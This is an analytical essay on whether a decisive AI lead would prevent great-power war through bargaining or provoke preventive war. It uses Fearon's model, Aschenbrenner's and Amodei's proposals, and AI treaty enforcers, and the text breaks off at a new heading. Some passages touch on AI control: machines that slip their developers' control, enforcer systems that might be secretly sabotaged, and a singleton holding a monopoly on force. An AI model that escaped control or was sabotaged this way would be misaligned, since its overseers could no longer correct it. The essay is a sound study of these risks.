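# Would a decisive AI advantage end great-power war or concentrate power?

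## What a decisive AI advantage is and why states fight

Several AI companies in the United States, and some developers in other countries, are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks, including those that matter in war and research, is usually called *superintelligence*. Some strategists expect that a state with sole control of it could disarm its rivals, or could build drones, factories and missile defences too fast for anyone to match. Suppose the United States expects to reach that position in three years, and China sees it coming. (The same logic applies with the countries reversed.) China could attack while it still has some chance of winning, negotiate for the best terms available, or submit to whatever terms the Americans set. The United States could press on, slow down or offer a deal. People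 disagree about which of these would happen and whether a peace reached this way would be worth having.

### What counts as decisive

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". This requires more than the power to destroy, since a state with a large nuclear arsenal can wreck a rival's cities and still fail to make it obey. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, domination may also require safety against existing and future attacks. The level required also changes over time, since a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year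 1000 might not be enough today.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could win any battle but depended on a rival's factories would fall short, as would one that lost its lead to theft after two years. Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI would probably not meet this standard, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear.

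A state that is certain to win a war may still lose a lot by fighting it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls a state's advantage "decisive" if it has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any adversary, and "overwhelming" if it can also achieve them with negligible losses. A United States certain to defeat China might still lose a city to a missile that survived the first attack, give up valuable trade, or divert resources from an AI-driven economic boom. It could therefore have purely selfish reasons to leave China alone. Delaney adds that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week ahead of China would not make the United States supreme.

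An advantage is a capacity that its holder might choose not to use. Patell and Guest call it *trampling* when the holder uses it to undermine another country's survival. If a holder used its advantage to the full extent, the result would be what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, with no external rival able to challenge it.

### Where the lead would come from

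*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual reasoning behind these forecasts from the published statements of people who hold it. In this argument, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace, and the systems can also design faster chips or ease energy shortages. The project with the best AI then also has the best AI researchers, so even a small lead grows at an increasing rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and author of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress becomes explosive.

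A state with a lead in AI still has to turn it into *hard power*, the means of physical coercion. Amadori and colleagues list possible forms, including coordinated drone swarms, new biological weapons and cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each missile an opponent can fire.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a less dramatic example. If by 2030 AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, a decade would bring a century's worth of advances. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them was first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be at the end of the boat's working life. A force that depends on staying hidden might no longer be able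 to hide, even though nobody had built a new superweapon.

Economic growth is a slower route. A country whose economy grows several times faster than its rivals' can eventually outspend them on everything. Pruet and colleagues observe that general shifts in economic and technological strength have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. They ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's computing capacity could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open.

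Each of these links is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes from the sceptics the point that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes a battle. Espionage might also give the leader's secrets to its rivals. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI researchers that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot do so to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. These objections concern how fast a lead grows at least as much as how large it becomes, and that speed affects the risk of war. In the analysis by Pruet and colleagues, a lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually. But waiting can look worse than fighting if a small lead quickly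 becomes decisive.

### The bargaining model of war

Whether a decisive AI advantage would lead to war depends on why states fight. The standard starting point in political science is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever border the fighting eventually produces. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two governments failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred. A government's belief that it would gain from war does not explain that failure.

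In Fearon's argument, states A and B dispute something they can divide, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B does with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting itself. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

A peaceful division gives A a share *x* and B the remaining 1 − *x*. A prefers it to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This *bargaining range* has a width of *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so it exists whenever fighting causes any losses.

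Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 100. A, the stronger, has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B, so B will let A have up to 90. Any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. If A gets 80, each side saves the 10 it would have spent on war. Fearon's example is an even contest for $100 in which each side pays $20 to fight. War is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

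In this model, being weak does not make a state more likely to face a war. If A's chance of victory falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the range moves from 70–90 to 40–60 but stays just as wide. Relative power determines the terms of the deal, and there is room for a deal because both sides would lose something by fighting. Fearon measures those losses against the value of the prize, so the same casualties count for less in a contest over national survival than in a quarrel over fishing rights.

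In these symbols, Delaney's decisive advantage puts *p* close to 1, and an overwhelming one also puts *a* close to zero. A will never accept less than *p* − *a*, so B can keep at most 1 − *p* + *a*. When A is certain to win, this shrinks to *a*, which is what A would lose by fighting. If *a* is tiny, a settlement still exists on paper, but it looks very much like surrender. For this reason, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the same model to conflict between people and machines, restricts it to opponents of roughly comparable power. Goldstein remarks that strategic models don't apply to humans who step on anthills.

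The result assumes that the stake is divisible and that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. It also assumes that leaders don't love gambling for its own sake, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Finally, he treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out rulers who gain from a war while their soldiers and citizens bear the losses. This is a serious simplification, but Fearon wanted to find out what could still drive states to war if their leaders were rational and took the losses into account.

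### Three ways for bargaining to fail

One answer is *private information*. In the example with a stake of 100, suppose A still puts its chance of victory at 80 per cent, but B believes A's chance is only 50 per cent. A insists on at least 70. B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it insists on at least 40. These demands total 110, so no division can satisfy both. In general, the range of acceptable divisions disappears once the gap between the two estimates (here 30 points) exceeds the total cost of the war (here 20).

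The two governments often cannot settle a disagreement like this by sharing what they know, because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state that looks stronger gets a better deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a state that plans to rely on surprise has a reason to hide what it can do. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who suggests that Japan's policy of military secrecy may have been partly responsible.

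This kind of bargaining looks difficult with AI because its capabilities are hard to observe. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on special paper filters over the following days and weeks, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute essay that recounts the episode, offers little hope of a comparable way to detect advances in AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the photograph gives little idea of how good the software inside has become. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its forces. Nobody has fought a war with superintelligent systems either, so two military staffs with identical facts could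 still reach opposite forecasts. Fearon would class that disagreement as a limit of human reasoning and exclude it from the strictly rational account, but it would be just as dangerous.

A *commitment problem* can prevent a deal even when both sides have complete information. Both want the agreement, but one of them will later be able to break it without penalty. Suppose A is about to become much stronger. It would promise B a permanent 30 per cent share in return for peace today, and B would accept if it could believe the promise. But once A is stronger, B's threat to fight will carry little weight, and A can take the share back. No court or police force can hold A to its word. Using a model of shifting power, Fearon argues that this inability to make a believable promise, rather than the growth of power itself, causes *preventive war*, an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger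 later. He finds related problems where striking first brings a large military benefit, and in disputes over strategic territory, where a concession can make its new owner stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips may resemble strategic territory in this respect, because a state that gave them up in a settlement would increase the lead it feared.

This mechanism is the more troublesome one for the AI question. Better intelligence and inspections can narrow a disagreement about who would win, but they do much less to make a promise credible when the state making it expects to be able to break it without punishment. A state with a decisive strategic advantage is, by definition, in that position.

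Finally, the stake may be *indivisible*. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Sole control of superintelligence may seem indivisible, since only one party can hold it, but the holder could share the wealth and security it brings. The commitment problem would then return, because the others might not trust the holder to keep sharing.

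None of these conditions makes war certain. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but denies that they are sufficient, since governments face uncertainty in many disputes that they still settle. On Gartzke's account, explaining why one crisis ended in fighting comes close to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The bargaining model can identify what would make war more likely, but it cannot show that a given AI lead would cause a war or rule one out.

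### The security dilemma and the Thucydides trap

In the *security dilemma*, which John Herz described in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978, one state's efforts to make itself safer can make another less safe, even if nobody intends it. AI worsens the problem because the same computers serve civilian and military purposes. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country, and governments will have access to what that money produces. A nervous neighbouring state can therefore see a data centre that a company builds to sell software as a potential weapons laboratory.

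The dilemma explains an arms race more easily than a war. If one state arms and a second attacks out of fear, Fearon asks why the two did not strike a bargain if the first saw the attack coming. If it did not, the problem was miscalculation, and the question is why diplomacy failed to correct it. Fear prevents a settlement only when combined with private information or a commitment problem, but either may arise quickly in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that worry about a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to attack.

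The *Thucydides trap* is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Open's *Why Xi Invoked Thucydides* (2026) credits the idea to Graham Allison of the Harvard Kennedy School, who named it after the ancient historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Xi Jinping raised it with Donald Trump at their Beijing summit on 14 May 2026 and spoke of overcoming it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's Xi Jinping warns of world being at 'crossroads'* (2026). The phrase describes a pattern but doesn't explain what causes the war. A rising state has every reason to make concessions to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so a change in the balance of power cannot by itself explain a war. The Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* likewise rejects deterministic readings and describes the relationship as managed rivalry. AI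 could also reverse the roles usually assigned to the two countries, with China rising and the United States trying to hold its place. An American breakthrough would leave China as the power in relative decline, with the motive to strike early.

### Four positions

Aschenbrenner expects a settlement. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits, and that they will have no better option than to accept. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a related hope, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would act well before that point and sabotage or strike an AI project that threatened to dominate them. Corin Katzke and Gideon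 Futerman also warn that a race invites preventive war. Others worry about what would follow even a peaceful victory. Maurizio Tinnirello writes about AI and global hegemony, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a monopoly on superintelligence could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote on the subject with Nikita Lalwani, doubts that the advantage would be decisive. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even very advanced states. Coates and Fearon lean the same way, and Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

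## The case that a large enough lead would make rivals settle

In the bargaining model, a state that is sure to lose a war and suffer badly in it should accept almost any terms. People who expect AI to end great-power war mostly reason this way, though they disagree about when the bargain would come. Some expect one state or alliance to get so far ahead that resistance becomes pointless, and then to set the terms. Others think rivals could use AI systems to negotiate and enforce a deal before anyone has won, with every party giving up its hard power.

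### A lead too large to resist

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its soldiers had had time to dig in, which normally means an attacker needs three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours thanks to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's dead at 292 and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20- or 30-year lead in military technology. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap just as wide, because AI would compress a century of weapons research into less than a decade.

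But Iraq did fight, so the example better illustrates how a lead wins a war than how it prevents one. To settle, the weaker side must also know that it will lose. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to wait until the outcome is clear before making its offer. China and other adversaries would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with military power.

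He doubts that an earlier treaty would last. Under the arms control agreements of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. An AI treaty signed in the middle of a close race would be more like an agreement to hold no warheads. If a few months' lead can be decisive, a secret crash programme could decide the race, and each government would expect the other to start one.

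Waiting until the outcome is obvious also addresses the two main reasons bargaining fails. The governments no longer disagree about who would win, and the weaker one has no reason to fight now rather than later, because it has already lost its chance of winning. It may well doubt that the Americans will keep their promises, but it still has little reason to fight if a war would leave it with even less. A government that expects the stronger side to overthrow it even if it settles might still fight, since it has little left to lose.

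Reaching such a lead could be dangerous. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start, because rivals would have only a limited time to disable the leader's data centres before its lead became permanent. On his account, the offer of a deal comes after most of that danger has passed.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. Even a temporary lead might be enough. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on its adversaries, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition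 than fighting "a superior foe".

Amodei has since restated the idea twice. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that a democratic coalition with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and also contain them. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He described a coalition whose members share chips, defend one another and keep authority over their own affairs. It would begin with democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards. Joining would become steadily more attractive, and staying outside more disadvantageous. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, the coalition would contain and outcompete the regimes that remained committed to repression.

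A coalition that grows country by country does not need its rivals to surrender all at once, and the first members to join give others a reason to follow. But the coalition would also deny chips to its adversaries from the beginning, so China would learn that it was about to fall behind well before it had any reason to think it had lost.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also offer China's rulers different things. Aschenbrenner promises to leave their internal affairs alone. Amodei wants to limit the use of AI for repression inside autocracies, and favours helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Staying in power probably matters more to a ruling party than access to new medicines. If it believed Aschenbrenner's terms, it could accept them and survive,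 but Amodei's might require it to give up power, which it would fight to keep.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes the entente proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), thinks the winner of an AI race would have no benefits to share. If the West races, he argues, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He also thinks that developers are closer to building AI with human-level abilities across the board than to controlling it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark calls a "suicide race" both lose control to their own machines. His argument challenges the assumption that racing would produce a state that controls superintelligence, but leaves open whether rivals would settle with such a state.

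Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is real, and his answer is a longer lead. A country could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. The peaceful outcome he describes therefore depends on the United States getting about two years ahead and staying there, but he expects Chinese spies to steal the key advances unless American laboratories improve their security.

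### Bertrand Russell's world authority

The idea that a monopoly of force could bring peace is older than AI. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell (1945) called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He did not expect either Washington or Moscow to agree. As a less attractive alternative, he thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm.

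The Spectator (1947) describes how Russell defended the idea two years later. He dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile. He had a higher opinion of the Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control and inspection, which he thought might in effect stop countries from making bombs in peacetime. But he thought nothing would hold a government to the agreement once a war began. He believed only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent countries from making bombs in wartime too. Aschenbrenner has much the same worry about AI treaties, since both men doubt that governments would keep an agreement when they had the most to gain by breaking it.

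In this period Russell was also willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Perkins (1994) separates two positions attributed to Russell. One is that the West should simply attack. The other is that war should depend on Soviet behaviour, above all on whether the Soviet Union would accept world government or international control of atomic energy. The second position is a form of bargaining, in which a state with a temporary monopoly tries to get a permanent settlement without fighting by threatening a war it would win.

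After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Russell turned to denouncing both sides of the Cold War, but he still believed the standoff could not last. In 1951 he predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these happened. Both sides kept their arsenals, neither found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and politicians largely stopped talking about nuclear war as winnable. Anyone who applies Russell's reasoning to AI has to explain why the next standoff would be less stable than the one he misjudged. One answer is that Cold War military technology eventually stopped changing so quickly, and that AI would bring back rapid change.

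### What the weaker side would get

Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 100, as in the earlier examples, but A now has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost A 5 and B 10. War is worth 99 − 5 = 94 to A, so A will accept nothing below 94. War is worth 1 − 10 = −9 to B, so B would do better to hand over the entire stake than to fight. Every settlement that both prefer to war therefore leaves B with between 0 and 6. If A can make a single offer and refuse to negotiate, B may get nothing.

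The most that B can hold out for depends on how much A would lose by fighting:

| Cost of war to A | Least A would accept | Most B could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 6 |
| 2 | 97 | 3 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 0 | 99 | 1 |

The 1 in the last row comes from B's remaining 1 per cent chance of victory. If A were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting, B would have no leverage to demand anything in a settlement.

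B's losses don't appear in the table because they give B no leverage. If war would cost B 50 instead of 10, B would be even more anxious to avoid it, but A would still demand at least 94. B gets better terms only if it can do more damage to A, which is why Delaney's distinction between a decisive and an overwhelming advantage matters so much to the weaker side.

The hegemonic argument is a good reason to expect peace once a lead is complete, but not fair terms, because the same calculation implies very bad terms for the loser. Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits might be generosity, or it might be a concession to prevent last-minute sabotage. If it is a concession, B has the most bargaining power before A's lead is complete, and A has the least reason to keep the promise afterwards.

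Even if AI creates so much wealth that a sliver would satisfy everyone, the amount B can hold out for grows with that wealth only if B has some chance of winning a war. Suppose the stake grows from 100 to 10,000, while A's odds of winning stay at 99 per cent and war would still cost it 5. A now insists on 9,895, and B can hold out for as much as 105, which is more than the whole of the old stake. But 100 of that 105 comes from B's 1 per cent chance of winning. If A becomes certain to win, B can hold out for at most 5, however rich the world has become, though it might still receive far more if A chose to give it.

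### A deal before anyone has won

An earlier deal would give the weaker side much more. If A had only a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting, A would accept anything above 50 and B could keep between 30 and 50. The obstacle is the commitment problem, since A expects to be stronger later. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that AI could remove this obstacle and so end Thucydides traps.

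On this argument, rivalry is expensive even in peacetime. Great powers pay for large armed forces mainly because other great powers do, and all would be richer if they stopped together. But none will stop alone, because it could not rely on a neighbour's promise to leave it in peace.

Within a country, people routinely solve this problem. Two firms that distrust each other can sign a contract because a court will punish whichever one breaks it. States have occasionally created a similar enforcer for themselves. The American states handed control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that also bind the other members. But there has never been a global institution that rival great powers would trust with enough force to coerce them all.

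An AI system might be able to fill that gap. Engineers might be able to give strong guarantees that a system in charge of weapons would keep following a fixed set of rules, which no human institution can offer. Such a system could also examine each side's secrets without passing them on, and punish a government that broke the agreement. The AI systems would have to be able to work out a deal, and political leaders would have to trust them enough to sign it, though they would not need to understand every detail.

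That degree of trust sounds far-fetched today, but by the time the question arises, AI may already be running much of each country's economy and armed forces, and leaders would rely every day on the systems recommending the deal. The trust also doesn't have to be complete. In the original example, where A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, A gets 70 from war and might get 80 from a deal. If a treacherous enforcer would leave A with nothing, A should still sign as long as it puts the chance of treachery below one in eight. B, which gets 10 from war and 20 from the deal, could tolerate a chance of up to one in two.

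The same calculation favours a deal much less when one side is far ahead. A state that expects 94 from war and 97 from a deal should refuse the deal if it sees more than about a 3 per cent chance of betrayal. So this kind of settlement is easiest to reach between rough equals, and it may become impossible as one of them pulls ahead.

The settlement could be negotiated in stages. Two governments might start with a limit on one type of weapon, let AI systems police it, and add more limits if that worked. The argument is that once a deal acceptable to everyone exists, each party would rather give up its hard power permanently than leave the balance open to a future challenge. On this view, small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly by the standards of diplomacy. The result would be a *singleton* with a monopoly on force, though the parties could choose to leave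 other parts of life open to competition.

A permanent settlement would be harder to accept than it sounds. A great power would not be bound by an enforcer it could switch off, so the enforcer would need enough weapons to defeat any government that changed its mind. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a bargain between two of them would leave seven to persuade, buy out or disarm. The terms would also reflect the balance of power at signing and the aims of whoever held power then, so bad aims could become permanent too.

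*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a less drastic bargain in which states keep their autonomy and their defences. Drexler thinks advanced AI could design and build defensive systems at enormous scale, and could help each side check that the other's forces are also defensive. In his stylised payoffs, each side gains 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each gambles on gaining or losing 100.

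On those figures, a state would need to be at least 97.5 per cent sure of winning a race before it preferred racing to mutual cooperation. But cooperation has to be mutual. If the rival disarms, seeking domination is worth 100 instead of 95. If the rival also seeks domination, an even gamble is better than a certain loss of 100. A state that cannot influence its rival's choice therefore does better by racing either way, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. For this reason, *Coercive Cooperation* depends on defences and checks good enough to stop either side from gaining by betrayal.

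Drexler also thinks governments could press a reluctant rival to accept a bargain that served the rival's own interests. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what the state would do anyway because of its own interests. A warning that an uncontrolled arms race could destroy both countries may be more believable and less provocative than a threat.

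### Where the bargaining could fail

Governments might forbid their AI systems to bargain. An ordinary ban would not matter much, since leaders could negotiate in person or use a different system. But the technology that makes promises credible would also make ultimatums credible, and it would matter if a country had used it to make itself incapable of compromise. A government might do this on purpose, because its rivals would then have to choose between conceding and fighting. If two governments did it with incompatible demands, no deal would be possible.

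Rivals could gain from settling even if their goals were incompatible and they could not divide the stake. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against B, they could instead hold a lottery that gave A the same chance. With a stake of 100, A's expected return would rise from 70 to 80 and B's from 10 to 20, because each would avoid losing 10 in the war. The loser would have to accept the result, and an enforcer could help ensure that.

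The reasoning does change if the parties value each other's losses for their own sake, because they then count some of the war's destruction as a benefit. Suppose war would cost each side 10 points, which normally leaves a bargaining range 20 points wide. If each side counts a loss of 2 to its rival as worth a gain of 1 to itself, the range shrinks to just under 7 points. If each values the rival's loss as much as its own gain, the range disappears. If only one side is that spiteful, the range halves to 10 points, since the other side is still willing to make concessions to avoid war. Complete mutual spite seems unrealistic for states, but milder versions are fairly common. Drexler admits that his payoffs may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil.

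A harder problem is that the parties may be unable to trust what they learn about the enforcer. Examining an AI system's parameters is not enough to show how it will behave. Two countries could train a new system together, but one of them might secretly sabotage it, and they would also have to check any tool for detecting sabotage. Supporters can reply that people make contracts and treaties without reading one another's minds, and that a deal needs only enough verification to beat the alternative. That is reasonable, but how much verification is enough depends on how much each side would lose if it were wrong, and a state that accepted this deal would be handing over the weapons it would need to correct the mistake.

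The most serious doubt is that, as the stakes rise, a government may find the prospect of losing intolerable and attack before any enforcer is ready. Supporters accept that rapid change makes commitment problems worse, but think higher stakes also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate. The bargaining model partly supports the pessimists. In the earlier example, where the stake was 100, the two sides had to disagree by more than 20 percentage points about who would win before a deal became impossible. If the stake rises to 1,000 and the cost of war stays the same, a disagreement of more than 2 points is enough.

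AI-enabled weapons could offset this by making war more destructive. If the damage from war rises as fast as the stake, the room for disagreement stays the same. Governments may also dislike gambling with their survival, and so prefer a guaranteed share to an equal chance of everything or nothing. But they can choose a guaranteed share only if someone can guarantee it. The argument for AI enforcement therefore holds only if trustworthy enforcers arrive before any state comes within reach of a decisive lead. Nobody has shown that they will, and building trust in such systems could easily take longer than building them.

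### Shortening the ambiguous period

If the most dangerous time is the approach to advanced AI, there may be a case for getting through it quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes differing views on this. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many domains. Until it arrives, governments cannot tell how capable their rivals' systems are or what their rivals would do with them, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty about each other led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea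 and Cuba.

Kreps thinks AGI could reduce misunderstanding by helping leaders forecast the effects of their actions, such as the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a blockade would escalate. She does not expect one country's dominance to bring peace. Governments and companies would run their own forecasting systems but test them under common rules. Kreps argues that the uniformity critics often complain about in AI writing and art would be useful in a crisis, since two governments whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

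Kreps's argument assumes that outsiders can follow the progress of AI through published tests, computing use and disclosures by developers. She acknowledges that this openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that conceals it. China, for instance, might judge that secrecy gave it an advantage. She also accepts that leaders could trust the forecasts too much and let errors build up from one decision to the next. Without openness, faster AI development would mean larger changes that outsiders could not see.

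Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, thinks speed is part of the problem. In his chapter of the same collection, he points out that leading companies sometimes used to hold new models back for months, while outside testers now often get only days or weeks, and he attributes part of the change to competition. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes a long, ambiguous period easy to imagine. Brundage, however, expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Amodei likewise thinks powerful AI is likely if present trends continue for a year or two. On this shorter timetable, the ambiguous period will end soon whatever governments do, and they have little time to create the openness on which Kreps's argument depends.

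The commitment problem would remain even if both sides knew their exact chances of winning. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that China would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 1 per cent chance in two years. Accurate forecasts would prevent a war caused by miscalculation, but China would also know exactly how much it stood to lose by waiting.

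## The case that an approaching advantage invites preventive war

Because of the commitment problem, a government that expects to be much weaker in two years may fight this year, even if its rival wants peace and offers generous terms. Several writers therefore expect the approach of a decisive AI advantage to be more dangerous than the advantage itself.

### When no offer is large enough

Fearon studied this problem with a model in which two states divide a stake repeatedly instead of once. Suppose the stake yields 1 in each period, and both states value a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain today. All the yields together are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If the states fight, the winner keeps every yield from then on. The rising state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war that starts now and a 0.95 chance of winning a war that starts in any later period. Both states know all these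 numbers.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus its losses from the fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this period, and only if the rising state gives up the entire yield. From next period its chance of victory is 5 per cent, so fighting would then be worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, minus its losses, and the rising state has no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is worth little more than 1, so the declining state does better to attack now if its losses would be less than 4.

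Neither state in this example has miscalculated. An equal split of every future yield would be worth 5 to each state, which is better than war for both. The declining state refuses this deal because its rival would gain by breaking it next period, and nothing could stop the rival from doing so. A larger payment today might make up for that risk, but the rising state can only hand over what it already has. This limit is serious for AI because most of the wealth a leading country might promise to share does not exist yet.

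The declining state's decision depends heavily on how strong its rival already is. In every row below, the rising state will have a 0.95 chance of winning from the next period on.

| Rising state's chance of winning now | Declining state attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | never attacks |

In the last row, war is worth 1 minus its cost, and the declining state can get at least that much by accepting this period's yield. So even if Aschenbrenner is right that China would settle with a United States that had already won the race, China might still attack a year earlier.

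The speed of the change matters too. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.05, one each period. The declining state could still get 5 by fighting at the start, if war caused it no losses. If it waited one period, its chance of winning would fall only to 0.45, and war would then be worth 4.5, or 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 in today's terms. A concession worth 0.95 now would therefore make waiting as good as fighting. The rising state can make that concession and the one needed at every later step, so the gradual shift causes no war, although the same total shift did when it happened all at once.

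Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies the related problems Fearon found in first-strike advantages and strategic territory. One of Powell's examples is the Munich crisis, in which the fate of Czechoslovakia affected both sides' later bargaining power. An AI race could combine all these problems, since a leader might soon be much stronger, a surprise cyberattack might work far better than a delayed one, and the two sides might be bargaining over chips.

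Heavy expected losses discourage preventive war. In the first example, the declining state holds back if it expects to lose 4 or more by fighting, which is 40 per cent of the stake's value. The losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed that in most disputes, though a government that expected to be overthrown might disagree. But a state that would never risk nuclear retaliation to stop an AI project might still try something less dangerous, such as hacking it.

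### Mutual assured AI malfunction

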